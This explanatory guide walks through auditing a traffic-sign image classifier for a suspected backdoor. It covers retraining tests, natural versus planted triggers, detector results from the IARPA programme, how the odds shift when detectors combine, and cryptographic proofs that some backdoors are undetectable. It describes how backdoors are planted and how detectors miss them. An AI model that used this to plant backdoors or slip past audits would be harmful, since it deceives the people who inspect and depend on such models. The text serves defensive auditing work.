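- a trustworthy set of sign images with the suspected images added

They would then paste the incident sticker onto fresh stop signs, test every model on the same images, and measure how often each classifies them as "speed limit 50". If the rate is high in the first and third versions and low in the second, the surrogate's backdoor depends on the suspected images. If the rate is also high in the fourth, those images can create the backdoor without the rest of the dataset.

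Training involves chance, so it needs several runs with the suspected images and several without. With three runs each, all three results with the images would exceed all three without them 5% of the time even if the images had no effect. With five runs each, this falls to 1 in 252, or 0.4%. Training one network on 50,000 small photographs took Dey and Islam about 56 minutes, so 20 runs on a dataset of similar size would take less than a day.

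A backdoor counts as gone when the retrained model misclassifies triggered images as the target class no more often than a clean model does. Even when trained with correct labels, the network in the dog-to-cat experiment classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, compared with 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. A rate of 6% after retraining would therefore mean that the backdoor was completely removed for dogs but not for trucks.

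If the success rate stays high, the removed images may still be poison, because the poisoned images left in the dataset can be enough to keep the backdoor working. In one test by Dey and Islam, deleting 45% of the false labels instead of 28% changed the attack success rate by only about two percentage points. Investigators can check whether the removed images are poison by adding them to the trustworthy set, as in the fourth version.

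Only the supplier can run the same test with the real training procedure and any private data. The company could give the supplier the list of suspected images and ask for two new models, one trained with those images and one without. Investigators could then test both models with the sticker, and the supplier would not have to reveal the rest of its data.

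## Which findings indicate tampering

Few investigations will get as far as retraining. The delivery company may have found only a high anomaly index for one class, or a small patch that makes the classifier label most stop signs "speed limit 50". Either finding is stronger evidence of tampering the less often a clean model would produce it.

### Natural triggers

The main innocent explanation is a natural trigger, which comes from a shortcut in ordinary training data. A network learns any feature that predicts the label, even one a person would consider irrelevant. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of tennis balls in ImageNet, where adding one to an unrelated picture can make a classifier choose "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers of small photographs. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that learns from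 aerial images that schools have soccer fields, and then labels a military base with a soccer field as a school.

Natural and planted triggers work the same way. A white 4-by-4-pixel square fixes 48 of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image and leaves the rest free to vary. If the network gives one label to nearly every image with those 48 values, the square is a trigger. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of trigger this way and explains that a natural one can form when a strong pattern in clean data is associated with a single label.

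Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to classify them as "cat". Someone photographing cats in hats could have produced much the same dataset without intending an attack. The team concludes that no method can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. *Neural Cleanse*, for example, assumes that the trigger is small, and spectral signatures assume that the network represents poisoned images differently from clean ones.

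Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one where adding a training image containing it changes the model's output most. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. This assumption is sensible for cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't help an investigator decide whether the strongest feature got there by accident.

Natural triggers are also common, so a small trigger with a high success rate does not prove tampering. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 models from the internet, 40 of them image classifiers, and found at least one natural trigger in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to one class. The planted patch they compared it with covered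 4.6%.

Whether a strong warp is better evidence of tampering than a strong patch depends heavily on the search method. In 20 classifiers of small photographs, natural patches had an average success rate of 88%, compared with 68% for colour filters and 32% for warps, which would suggest that a strong warp is better evidence. However, BEAGLE's search found warps that worked on 80% of images in clean models.

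Blending may help to separate natural from planted triggers. When STRIP's cut-off was set for 1% false alarms, its miss rate for natural patches was below 20% on only 3 of 20 ImageNet classifiers. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers consist of features the model normally uses, which blending mixes with those of the other image. Low entropy across many blends with the company's stickers would therefore slightly favour a planted trigger.

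Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, claim a broader kind of control over unaltered classifiers. Using only queries, they searched for changes to input images that made the classifiers serve a purpose the attacker chose. This differs from a sticker that sends most images to one class, but it is another reason not to infer tampering from trigger-like control alone.

### The clean models in the IARPA programme

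The IARPA programme's analysts knew which models were clean, so they could study the false alarms. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were each wrongly flagged as poisoned by at least half of the teams. Compared with random groups of clean models, these models had often received stronger adversarial training, in which a developer trains on slightly altered images to make the model resist evasion. In some rounds, they also tended to share a training dataset. Neither pattern held in every round, and many clean models with the same settings caused few false alarms.

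The analysts searched for natural triggers in a later set of traffic-sign models. They optimised patches of three sizes, on the sign and in the background, and repeated each search five times per model. Large patches worked on clean and tampered models alike, partly because the network treated them as the main sign. The most relevant patches were similar in size to the planted triggers, covering 5% to 15% of the sign. Except for those that rediscovered a planted trigger, none of these patches worked on more than 80% of images, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time.

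Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not distort the programme's measurements. That conclusion may not apply to other models, since the ones they studied had defences against evasion. For example, a natural trigger exceeded 80% on the ImageNet classifier with the 0.9% patch.

They also tried unoptimised patches. A plain black patch on the sign caused more errors than random noise or an unfamiliar sign did, so the company should add a black patch to the controls in its sticker experiment.

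Reese and colleagues suggest another way to find shortcuts, which is to compare a class's error rate under two conditions:

z = (error rate A − error rate B) ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*A + 1/*n*B))

Here *p* is the error rate for both groups together, and *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of images. Suppose the sign classifier misreads 40 of 400 stop signs with harmless stickers and 12 of 600 without stickers. The rates are 10% and 2%, *p* is 5.2%, and z is about 5.6, so the difference is far larger than chance would explain. The classifier would then have trouble with stickers in general, which would make the incidents less suspicious.

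In a trial on satellite images, the error rate for military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those from the rest of the day (z = −14.3). The analysts had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result. An investigator who does the same needs a much stricter cut-off than the usual absolute z-score of 2.

### Ex-Ray's comparison of features

If a clean model confuses two classes because of a natural trigger, that trigger usually consists of features that distinguish the classes anyway. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, found a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made a clean ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. It contained something like a junco's eyes and beak. Their tool, Ex-Ray, checks for this kind of overlap inside the network. It needs the weights, a few clean images of each class and a trigger that another scanner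 has already recovered:

1. Record the neuron values in one inner layer for stop signs and speed-limit signs.
2. Find the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two kinds of image, also swap the labels. The result is a mask with a number from 0 (leave this neuron alone) to 1 (swap it completely) for each neuron.
3. Make a second mask in the same way, using stop signs with and without the recovered trigger.
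4. Compare the masks. If they overlap enough, classify the trigger as natural.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can also act by suppressing stop-sign features. Copying values only from speed-limit signs to stop signs could miss this suppression.

The overlap is the sum of the smaller mask value for each neuron, divided by the smaller of the two mask totals. In this made-up example, the layer has five neurons:

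| Mask | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Overlap with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop vs speed limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Natural trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 ÷ 2, or 0.90 |
| Planted trigger | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 2, or 0.05 |

Sometimes two masks use different neurons but have the same effect. Ex-Ray therefore also tries each mask in place of the other, and classifies the trigger as natural if the labels still swap for more than 80% of images.

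Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to the ABS scanner, which they set to accept large triggers. ABS alone therefore caught most tampered models but raised many false alarms. The figures below are for models from the IARPA programme:

| Round and trigger | Tampered models caught, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, patch | 92% | 72% | 39% | 3% |
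| August 2020, filter | 94% | 74% | 53% | 6% |
| December 2020, patch | 93% | 79% | 41% | 9% |
| December 2020, filter | 85% | 59% | 66% | 8% |
| February 2021, patch | 96% | 73% | 70% | 11% |
| February 2021, filter | 92% | 67% | 75% | 9% |

On the August 2020 models, Ex-Ray also reduced *Neural Cleanse*'s false alarms from 332 to 73 among 552 clean models, but the number of tampered models caught fell from 180 to 127 out of 252. Ex-Ray is therefore most useful after a scanner has found something. A "natural" result does not clear a model, since Ex-Ray also labeled many planted triggers as natural.

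Ex-Ray can mistake a planted trigger for a natural one when the trigger resembles the normal difference between two classes. In one case the trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes of sign differed mainly in having a red or a white border. The same could happen with a white sticker with black marks on a stop sign, because speed-limit signs have black digits on white. Ex-Ray can also mistake a natural trigger for a planted one when two classes are so alike that almost any small pattern makes the classifier confuse them, because that pattern may not resemble what separates the classes.

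An attacker can also train the model so that triggered images resemble the target class inside the network. Liu and colleagues tested this attack against their own detection method. At a strength that defeated the method, it could detect the tampered model only by also flagging 65% of clean models. The tampered model's accuracy on clean images fell to 82% at that strength, compared with 89% under the mildest form of the attack.

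### One backdoor, many triggers

Recovered patterns often look unlike the attacker's trigger, partly because a poisoned model can respond to many patterns. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, made working triggers for poisoned models without seeing the originals. They first made each model less sensitive to tiny changes in an image by adding noise to many copies of it, removing the noise with another network, and taking the model's most common label. They then computed large changes that altered this label. In poisoned models, these changes often contained blocks of dense colour. A person cut out one of these blocks, or made a patch in its main colour, and pasted it onto other images.

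The team tried this on six poisoned ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes, and their best patch worked more often than the attacker's on all six. In one case, it worked on 89.2% of images, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's. Hiding the original trigger's colours did not prevent this. One trigger was black and white, like the pandas in the pictures it was added to. The team made a noisy patch that looked completely different and worked on 88.6% of images, compared with 75.8% for the original.

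In a user study, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method to judge whether models from an early IARPA set contained a backdoor. They were right 89% of the time, compared with 52% for five others who saw only maps of the most influential pixels. The first group's patches worked on 97% of images in poisoned models but caused errors on only 6% in clean ones. Tao and colleagues did find natural triggers in clean models, but they used an automated search that optimised every pixel. A patch cut out by hand that works on most images may therefore be better evidence of tampering than an optimised one.

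*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone who holds a secret key. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor. They reason that anyone with the model can find a substitute trigger, but their method covers only patches.

The class a patch sends images to is often a better clue than how the patch looks. In the IARPA patch search, the analysts examined small patches that made tampered models misclassify more than 80% of images. When the starting class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent the images to the attacker's target class. One did so even though the planted trigger was a colour filter. If the company's recovered patch sends stop signs to "speed limit 50", as the stickers do, this match matters more than any difference in shape or colour.

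### What a positive result is worth

Most flagged models are clean when tampering is rare, as in the earlier example with 5% false alarms. If 1 in 100 models is tampered with, a detector with the same 90% detection rate but 10% false alarms flags 90 tampered and 990 clean models out of 10,000. A flagged model then has about an 8% chance (90 ÷ 1,080) of having been tampered with.

If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 81 of those 90 tampered models and 99 of those 990 clean ones. A model flagged by both tests would then have an 81 ÷ 180, or 45%, chance of having been tampered with. The second test would not flag the other 9 tampered and 891 clean models, and the chance for any one of them would be back to 1%.

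Odds are often easier to work with. They are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds of tampering by the likelihood ratio, which here is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. For this detector the ratio is 9, so odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

On the August 2020 patch models, adding Ex-Ray to ABS made a positive result much stronger evidence of tampering, although the combination caught fewer tampered models. ABS alone had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so a positive result would raise a 1% chance of tampering to only 2.3%. With Ex-Ray, the ratio was about 21, and a positive result would raise the chance from 1% to 17%.

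Several of the stop signs that the company's classifier misread had stickers on them, so it is more likely to have been tampered with than a randomly chosen model. If investigators estimate a 20% chance of tampering from these incidents, one positive result from the 90% detector raises it to 69%. They should not count the incidents again as separate confirmation, because the 20% already includes them. They should also set the initial estimate before running the detector, because it is easy to adjust the estimate afterwards to fit the result.

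### Combining detectors

Two detectors seldom make independent errors. *Neural Cleanse* and K-Arm both search for small patches, so a natural patch is likely to trigger false alarms in both. Suppose investigators test two detectors on 200 clean reference models and each flags 20. If their errors were independent, both would flag about two of the same models. If both flag 12 of the same models, the second detector repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms. Even if it also repeats 95% of the correct detections, a second positive result raises the probability that the model is poisoned only from 8% to 13%. If the errors were independent, the probability would rise to 45%.

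In the first four rounds of the IARPA programme, all with image classifiers, the average correlation between the best submissions' scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. Some correlation is unavoidable, because accurate detectors agree whenever they are both right. If half the models were tampered with, two detectors with 90% detection, 10% false positives and independent errors would have a correlation of 0.64. But many submissions came from the same team, and some pairs gave almost identical scores.

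Reese and colleagues trained programs to combine the submissions' scores, then tested them on new models. They measured cross-entropy, for which lower is better. On the December 2020 models, the best combination scored 0.171, compared with 0.293 for the best single submission. On the August 2020 models, the same method scored 0.716, slightly worse than answering "50%" for every model, while the best single submission scored 0.383. The method had scored 0.267 on the models used to train it, so it had probably learned peculiarities of those models.

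Variety among the combined submissions seems to matter more than their number. Another combination for the December 2020 round used 17 submissions from three teams and scored 0.148, while five of those submissions, chosen from all three teams, scored 0.149. Combinations limited to one team scored about 0.08 to 0.23 worse. An investigator would probably gain more from a patch search and a test of the incident images than from three patch searches, but should check this by counting the errors the methods share on the reference models.

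### Grading the findings

Findings from different steps are more useful together than repeated positives from one kind of detector, because each can exclude a different rival explanation. From weakest to strongest, the main findings are:

| Finding | Explanation it excludes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One class has an outlying score | Normal variation between classes | A natural trigger |
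| Clean reference models have no comparable compact trigger | A natural trigger common to such models | A natural trigger peculiar to the supplier's data |
| The trigger matches the incident images | A weakness unrelated to the incidents | Somebody found a natural trigger and printed it |
| Public training data contain matching poison | A sticker designed only after training | The supplier used a clean copy of the data |
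| Retraining without the poison abolishes the effect | Harmless images that merely look suspicious | The supplier's model got its backdoor elsewhere |

An outlying score rules out normal variation only if clean models rarely score as high. Suppose the company trains 20 clean reference models and the suspect's anomaly index is higher than all of theirs. If the suspect were another clean model of the same kind, the chance of it having the highest of the 21 scores would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 reference models.

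The reference models have to go through the same trigger search as the suspect. Testing them with the suspect's trigger is not enough, because a natural trigger optimised on the suspect alone may fit that model's peculiarities and fail on the others. It would then look planted, even though a fresh search might find an equally good trigger in every reference model. Tao and colleagues found that most of their natural triggers worked on more than 70% of images in other models trained on the same data, but they had optimised each trigger on three models at once.

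If the company trains its reference models on a public dataset that contains the poison, they will learn the backdoor too, and a planted trigger will look natural. If it uses unrelated images instead, the models may not learn a shortcut that was present in the supplier's data, which would make a natural trigger look planted. The company should therefore use trustworthy images that resemble the supplier's as closely as possible, including images of signs with ordinary stickers.

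To link a recovered trigger to the incidents, investigators should test the sticker itself on fresh stop signs, then check that the sticker and the trigger lead to the same class and activate the same neurons. If the sticker works on the suspect model but on none of the reference models, an ordinary mistake is unlikely to explain the incidents. However, someone with access to the classifier could still have searched it for a natural trigger and printed the result, without tampering with the model.

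Finding altered images in public data that match the classifier's suspicious behavior makes an innocent explanation much less likely, provided the images existed before the supplier trained the model. Investigators need a dated archive or an old hash of the data to show this, because somebody could have added the images later. Retraining without those images leaves very little doubt about the cause only if the supplier does it with its real data and procedure and the behavior disappears.

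### From a backdoor to a culprit

The investigators may conclude that the model behaves as if it has a backdoor, that someone planted the backdoor, or that a particular party planted it. Each conclusion needs its own evidence.

The company has good reason to stop using the classifier if the sticker makes it label most fresh stop signs "speed limit 50" and the controls don't. This holds whether or not anyone tampered with the model, because an attacker could exploit a natural trigger just as easily. A natural trigger may even be harder to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five tampered models to ignore the triggers they had found. The smallest patch that still worked grew by an average of 78 pixels in the tampered models but only 34 in the clean ones.

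To conclude that someone planted the backdoor, investigators have to rule out both natural triggers and accidents in the data. A labelling contractor might have put a folder of stickered stop signs in the wrong class, but such a mistake would be hard to reconcile with hundreds of pixel-identical copies of one sticker, all with the same wrong label. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes how to find everyday objects that already appear beside the main subject in ImageNet pictures and could serve as triggers after careful relabelling. An attacker who did this would leave genuine photographs with some wrong labels, which might pass for careless work. Even a deliberately planted trigger may be harmless in intent, such as an owner's watermark.

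The model's behaviour is weak evidence of who was responsible. The person who put the stickers on the signs may not have planted the backdoor, since Sun and colleagues showed that someone with only the model can find working triggers. Poison in a public dataset does not implicate the supplier either, because the supplier may have downloaded the dataset in good faith. Investigators would have to use domain registrations, edit histories and account records to find out who controlled the images when they were altered.

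Earlier versions of the model can narrow the list. If the public base network responds to the same sticker after the company fine-tunes it on trustworthy signs, the cause probably predates the supplier's work. If the base network is clean and the supplier's first saved version already has the backdoor, it entered through the data or process the supplier used for training. If only the version in the vehicles has it, investigators should look at who could change the file after training. Each comparison identifies a stage and the people with access to it, but to name one of them, the company would need evidence of what that person did, such as a login, an upload or a message.

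## What an audit cannot rule out

The company may run every available test and find nothing. Some backdoors escape because the method used is too limited, and a better one might catch them. For example, a query search may lack the right template, or an inversion method may consider only small patches. But cryptographers have proved that for certain models, no practical test can reveal the backdoor, including tests nobody has invented yet. Each proof depends on conditions, most of which fit a traffic-sign classifier poorly.

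### Undetectability as a guessing game

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game. A referee flips a coin and gives the tester either an honest model or a tampered one. The tester examines it and guesses which it is. The tester's success is measured by

advantage = |2 × probability of a correct guess − 1|

A tester who is right half the time has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The advantage equals the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so a detector that flags 30% of tampered models and 18% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12 and is right 56% of the time.

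A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage over guessing, when telling a backdoored model from a clean one, shrinks towards zero as the model grows. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The definition has black-box and white-box versions, depending on the tester's access to the model. The tester may know the attack method but not the attacker's secret key.

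The undetectability result depends on what counts as an honest model. If real suppliers don't build their models the way the proof assumes honest ones are built, a backdoor that meets the definition of undetectable may still be easy to spot. An investigator may also learn little about one network of a given size from a proof about ever larger models.

### Backdoors locked with a digital signature

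The black-box theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody else can forge one in a reasonable time. The tampered model checks every image for a valid signature and overrides the ordinary classifier only if it finds one. Nearly all of cryptography assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If that assumption holds, such a backdoor exists for any training procedure.

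Searching for this kind of trigger by querying the model fails because a partly correct trigger has no effect. Copying a trigger from one image to another also fails because each trigger is a signature that works for only one image, and even someone who has seen many triggered images can't make a new one. Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor either, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same and further gradient training doesn't change it.

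Despite the theorem, an investigator who has the network definition could notice the signature check's unexplained operations without ever finding an image that activates them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea to image classification and reports that it requires considerable computation, so an unexplained delay might be another clue. The basic version needs exact pixel values, which a moving vehicle's camera would probably not capture from a printed sticker. A variant with error-correcting codes tolerates some noise.

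### Tampering with the random numbers

The white-box theorem covers random Fourier features, a method that multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, applies a cosine and trains only the final layer. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then switches the model's answer to the other of its two classes.

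Here the tester has all the weights and the training data, but any efficient test that found the regularity could also be used to solve lattice problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The paper gives a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random units. Most image classifiers, by contrast, have many layers, and the developer trains all of them.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the first of these backdoors with standard Python libraries. Their backdoored model with 64 inputs was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The right key reversed 86.9% of its answers, and a random key reversed 48.9%. After the team changed one setting, the right key reversed at least 99.8%. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no difference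 from a clean model.

That support is limited. The largest model had 128 inputs, while a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and the team did not establish that detection is hard at these sizes. The same tests also found no difference between two clean models, which checks for false alarms but doesn't show that the tests could have caught a real difference.

The key is the same for every input, so anyone with a triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Collins and colleagues add that stored inputs might expose an attacker who uses the key repeatedly. The theorem covers only the model, but the delivery company also has logs.

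### When unlimited computing would not help

These guarantees are computational. The honest and tampered models come from different distributions, but telling them apart would take too long. Statistical undetectability is stronger, because the two distributions nearly coincide and unlimited computing would hardly help. The usual measure is

total variation distance = ½ × sum over all possible models of |honest probability − tampered probability|

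Suppose only three models are possible. Honest training produces them with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and tampered training with probabilities of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18. The distance is ½ × (0.02 + 0 + 0.02), or 0.02. No tester can have an advantage larger than 0.02, so even the best would be right only 51% of the time.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove such a result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

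- The first layer is a table of random numbers that training never changes, and it has far fewer outputs than inputs.
- The remaining layers have bounded distortion, so they neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Adding the backdoor's key to an image changes every pixel but leaves the network's output almost the same. Without the key, finding any pair of distant inputs whose outputs are nearly as close is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This backdoor could mislead a system that compares images, but the company's incidents show the opposite effect, since a small sticker seems to change the label.

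If the first layer has *n* inputs and *m* outputs, the distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. This bound is 0.01 when there are 10,000 inputs per output. In the team's demonstration, the layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, which gives a bound of 0.57, too large to be a useful guarantee. The team left the exact distance for such networks to future work.

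The demonstration used small pictures of clothing and a network that converts each picture into a list of numbers for comparison. The team avoided an ordinary classifier because narrowing the output to ten classes would probably violate the second condition. A 43-class sign classifier would normally violate it too, and its developer would train the first layer.

Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the key to the Fourier-feature backdoor gives its owner little extra power, because outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial changes without it.

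### Pre-trained image classifiers

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided honest suppliers also scramble their finished networks with indistinguishability obfuscation. This cryptographic technique hides how a program works without changing its outputs, but it is still far too slow for practical use. A scrambled network would also not match a supplier's description of an ordinary residual network.

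*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) contains the result closest to the company's case. The attacker takes a finished image classifier and adds random noise and a weak hidden pattern to weights in its last, fully connected layers. A faint change to the whole image then activates the pattern. The paper compares this model with an honest one, a copy of the classifier with only the noise added. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient program can do this when the stretch is weak enough.

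The team tested the attack on German traffic signs, with ten runs for each network design. The last column shows the attack success rate after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on about 390 clean images:

| Network | Accuracy before tampering | Accuracy after tampering | Attack success rate | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Residual network | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
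| Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Neural Cleanse flagged three of the ten tampered residual networks and five of their ten noisy copies. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12. Part of this is probably due to chance, because the advantage can't be negative and each comparison used only ten models of each kind.

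The theorem's proof concerns ever wider layers, though, and evidently does not describe these networks well. The noisy copies of the residual network averaged 94.4% accuracy, seven points higher than the tampered models, so in the game, measuring accuracy on clean signs would distinguish many of the noisy copies from the tampered models. An investigator with only one suspect model, however, wouldn't know what accuracy to expect, and for the vision transformer the difference was only 0.4 points.

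The choice of honest model also matters. Under the theorem, a test could still flag both the tampered model and the noisy copy while passing networks left unchanged after ordinary training. Choudhary and colleagues count flagging the noisy copy as a false alarm because the copy is harmless. That is fair when judging a detector, but few suppliers have a reason to add such noise. Investigators who obtained the supplier's original weights could see that somebody had altered the last layers and ask why, even if they couldn't tell whether the alteration contained more than noise.

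*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also tries to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks.

### Which explanations the proofs affect

All of these attackers control the training or the finished weights. Someone who only adds images to a public dataset can't choose the supplier's random numbers, insert a signature check or edit the last layers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests, but does not prove, that attacks based on data poisoning probably cannot meet its definition of undetectability, because methods such as spectral signatures can expose them. Some poisoned datasets do escape those methods, but no proof here shows that a poisoned dataset must escape them.

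The proofs therefore mainly affect the second of the five explanations for the misread stop signs, that the supplier or somebody upstream tampered with the model. A provider of the base network could in principle do this too. But the attack by Choudhary and colleagues would probably not survive fine-tuning for new classes, which normally replaces the last layer, so it would have to come from somebody who handled the finished sign classifier.

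The signature backdoor also makes it harder to rule out tampering when a misread sign looks like the result of an evasion attack, since both attacks depend on the exact image. The proofs don't change how likely natural triggers or ordinary mistakes are.

Visible stickers also don't fit these backdoors well, since most of them use changes too faint to notice. If the sticker doesn't affect the classifier's output on fresh signs, the classifier could still have another kind of hidden backdoor, but the incidents would no longer be evidence for it.

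### Certified detection

Some detectors come with a guarantee for a limited class of backdoors. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, describe the first, whose name stands for certified backdoor detector. It needs a set of clean images and many queries:

1. Choose one correctly classified image from each class and make 1,024 copies of it with random noise.
2. For each image, record the share of its copies that the model assigns to each class.
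3. Average these shares over all the images. The largest average is the model's score.
4. Train clean reference models, compute their scores in the same way, and raise an alarm if the suspect's score is higher than nearly all of them.

Suppose there are four classes. In a clean model, nearly all the copies keep their label, so each class averages about 0.25. In a backdoored model, noise may push 30% of the copies from the other three classes into the target class, which raises the target's average to (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.475. With 100 reference models and the usual 5% significance level, the suspect model's score would have to be higher than the scores of at least 95 of them.

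CBD is certain to detect a backdoor if

trigger size < σ × (Φ⁻¹(1 − cut-off) − Φ⁻¹(1 − robustness))

Trigger size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, measured on the test image where it is largest. σ is the strength of the noise, and the cut-off is the score above which CBD raises an alarm. Robustness is the share of an image's noisy triggered copies that still receive the attacker's label, measured on the test image where that share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

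With σ = 1.15, a cut-off of 0.3 and a robustness of 0.95, the limit is 1.15 × (0.52 + 1.64), or about 2.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on a mid-grey background has a size of √(48 × 0.5²), or about 3.5, so the guarantee would cover only smaller or fainter triggers.

The tests on traffic signs show the same pattern. With faint random triggers of size 0.75 or less, CBD detected all 50 backdoored models, and the guarantee covered 49 of them. With visible squares, it detected 18 of 20, but the guarantee covered only three. It flagged no clean traffic-sign models. In these tests, CBD discarded the highest 20% of the reference scores, which raises the theoretical limit on false alarms from 5% to about 24%, even with many reference models.

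CBD's guarantee does not cover attacks with several triggers or target classes. CBD also fails to detect the WaNet warp, which stops working when noise is added. A signature backdoor that needs exact pixel values also fails the guarantee's robustness condition, so certified detection does not contradict the proofs that such backdoors can be undetectable. Investigators can't check this condition for an unknown trigger, but they can report which combinations of trigger size and robustness would have caused an alarm.

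### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach adapts an older method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program compute 27 + 40 = 67, then 58 − 40 = 18, then 67 + 18 = 85. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

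An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one chosen input gains nothing, because the user never submits that input directly. The method needs only queries and does not require finding the backdoor. It assumes the model is accurate on average, which the user can check.

The method's main restriction is that the correct labels must nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every kind of data. Nobody has shown that the label "stop" depends on a photograph's pixels in one of these ways, so the company can't yet use the method on its classifier.

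A simpler defence averages the classifier's answers over many copies of each image, each with random noise added. This can neutralise triggers that are much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. A malicious trainer can also corrupt the classifier's answers for all the images close to a chosen one, so that their average is wrong too.

For future models, the company could ask the supplier for a cryptographic proof that it followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers the company helped generate. Such proofs require much more computing than the training. They are also of little use when the company is paying for the supplier's expertise and can't specify the procedure.

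### Wording a negative finding

An audit report should not conclude that the model has no backdoor. It should state the scope of each search, how many backdoors the investigators planted in similar models to test the search, and how many of those it found. If a search finds all 20 planted backdoors, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, because a search with that rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time. Finding 60 out of 60 would raise this lower limit to about 95%.

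For the sign classifier, a properly worded finding might read:

The investigators searched for patches of up to 6 by 6 pixels that make the model in the file with the recorded hash classify at least 95% of stop signs as the same speed limit, and found none. The same search found all 20 backdoors of this kind that they had planted in similar models. The search did not cover larger patches, filters, warps or triggers that vary between images. Someone who controlled the training or the weights could have planted a backdoor that these tests cannot detect.

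The report should include the last sentence even if the investigators consider such an attack unlikely. The main reason to discount the attack is trust in the supplier, and the reader may know more about the supplier than the investigators do. If the supplier's records or a retraining test support that trust, the report should cite them separately, because they are evidence about how the model was made, not how it behaves.

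Investigators should be just as careful not to report a clean result as suspicious. A model with an undetectable backdoor would pass the same tests as often as a model without a backdoor, so only evidence from outside the model could change the odds between them.
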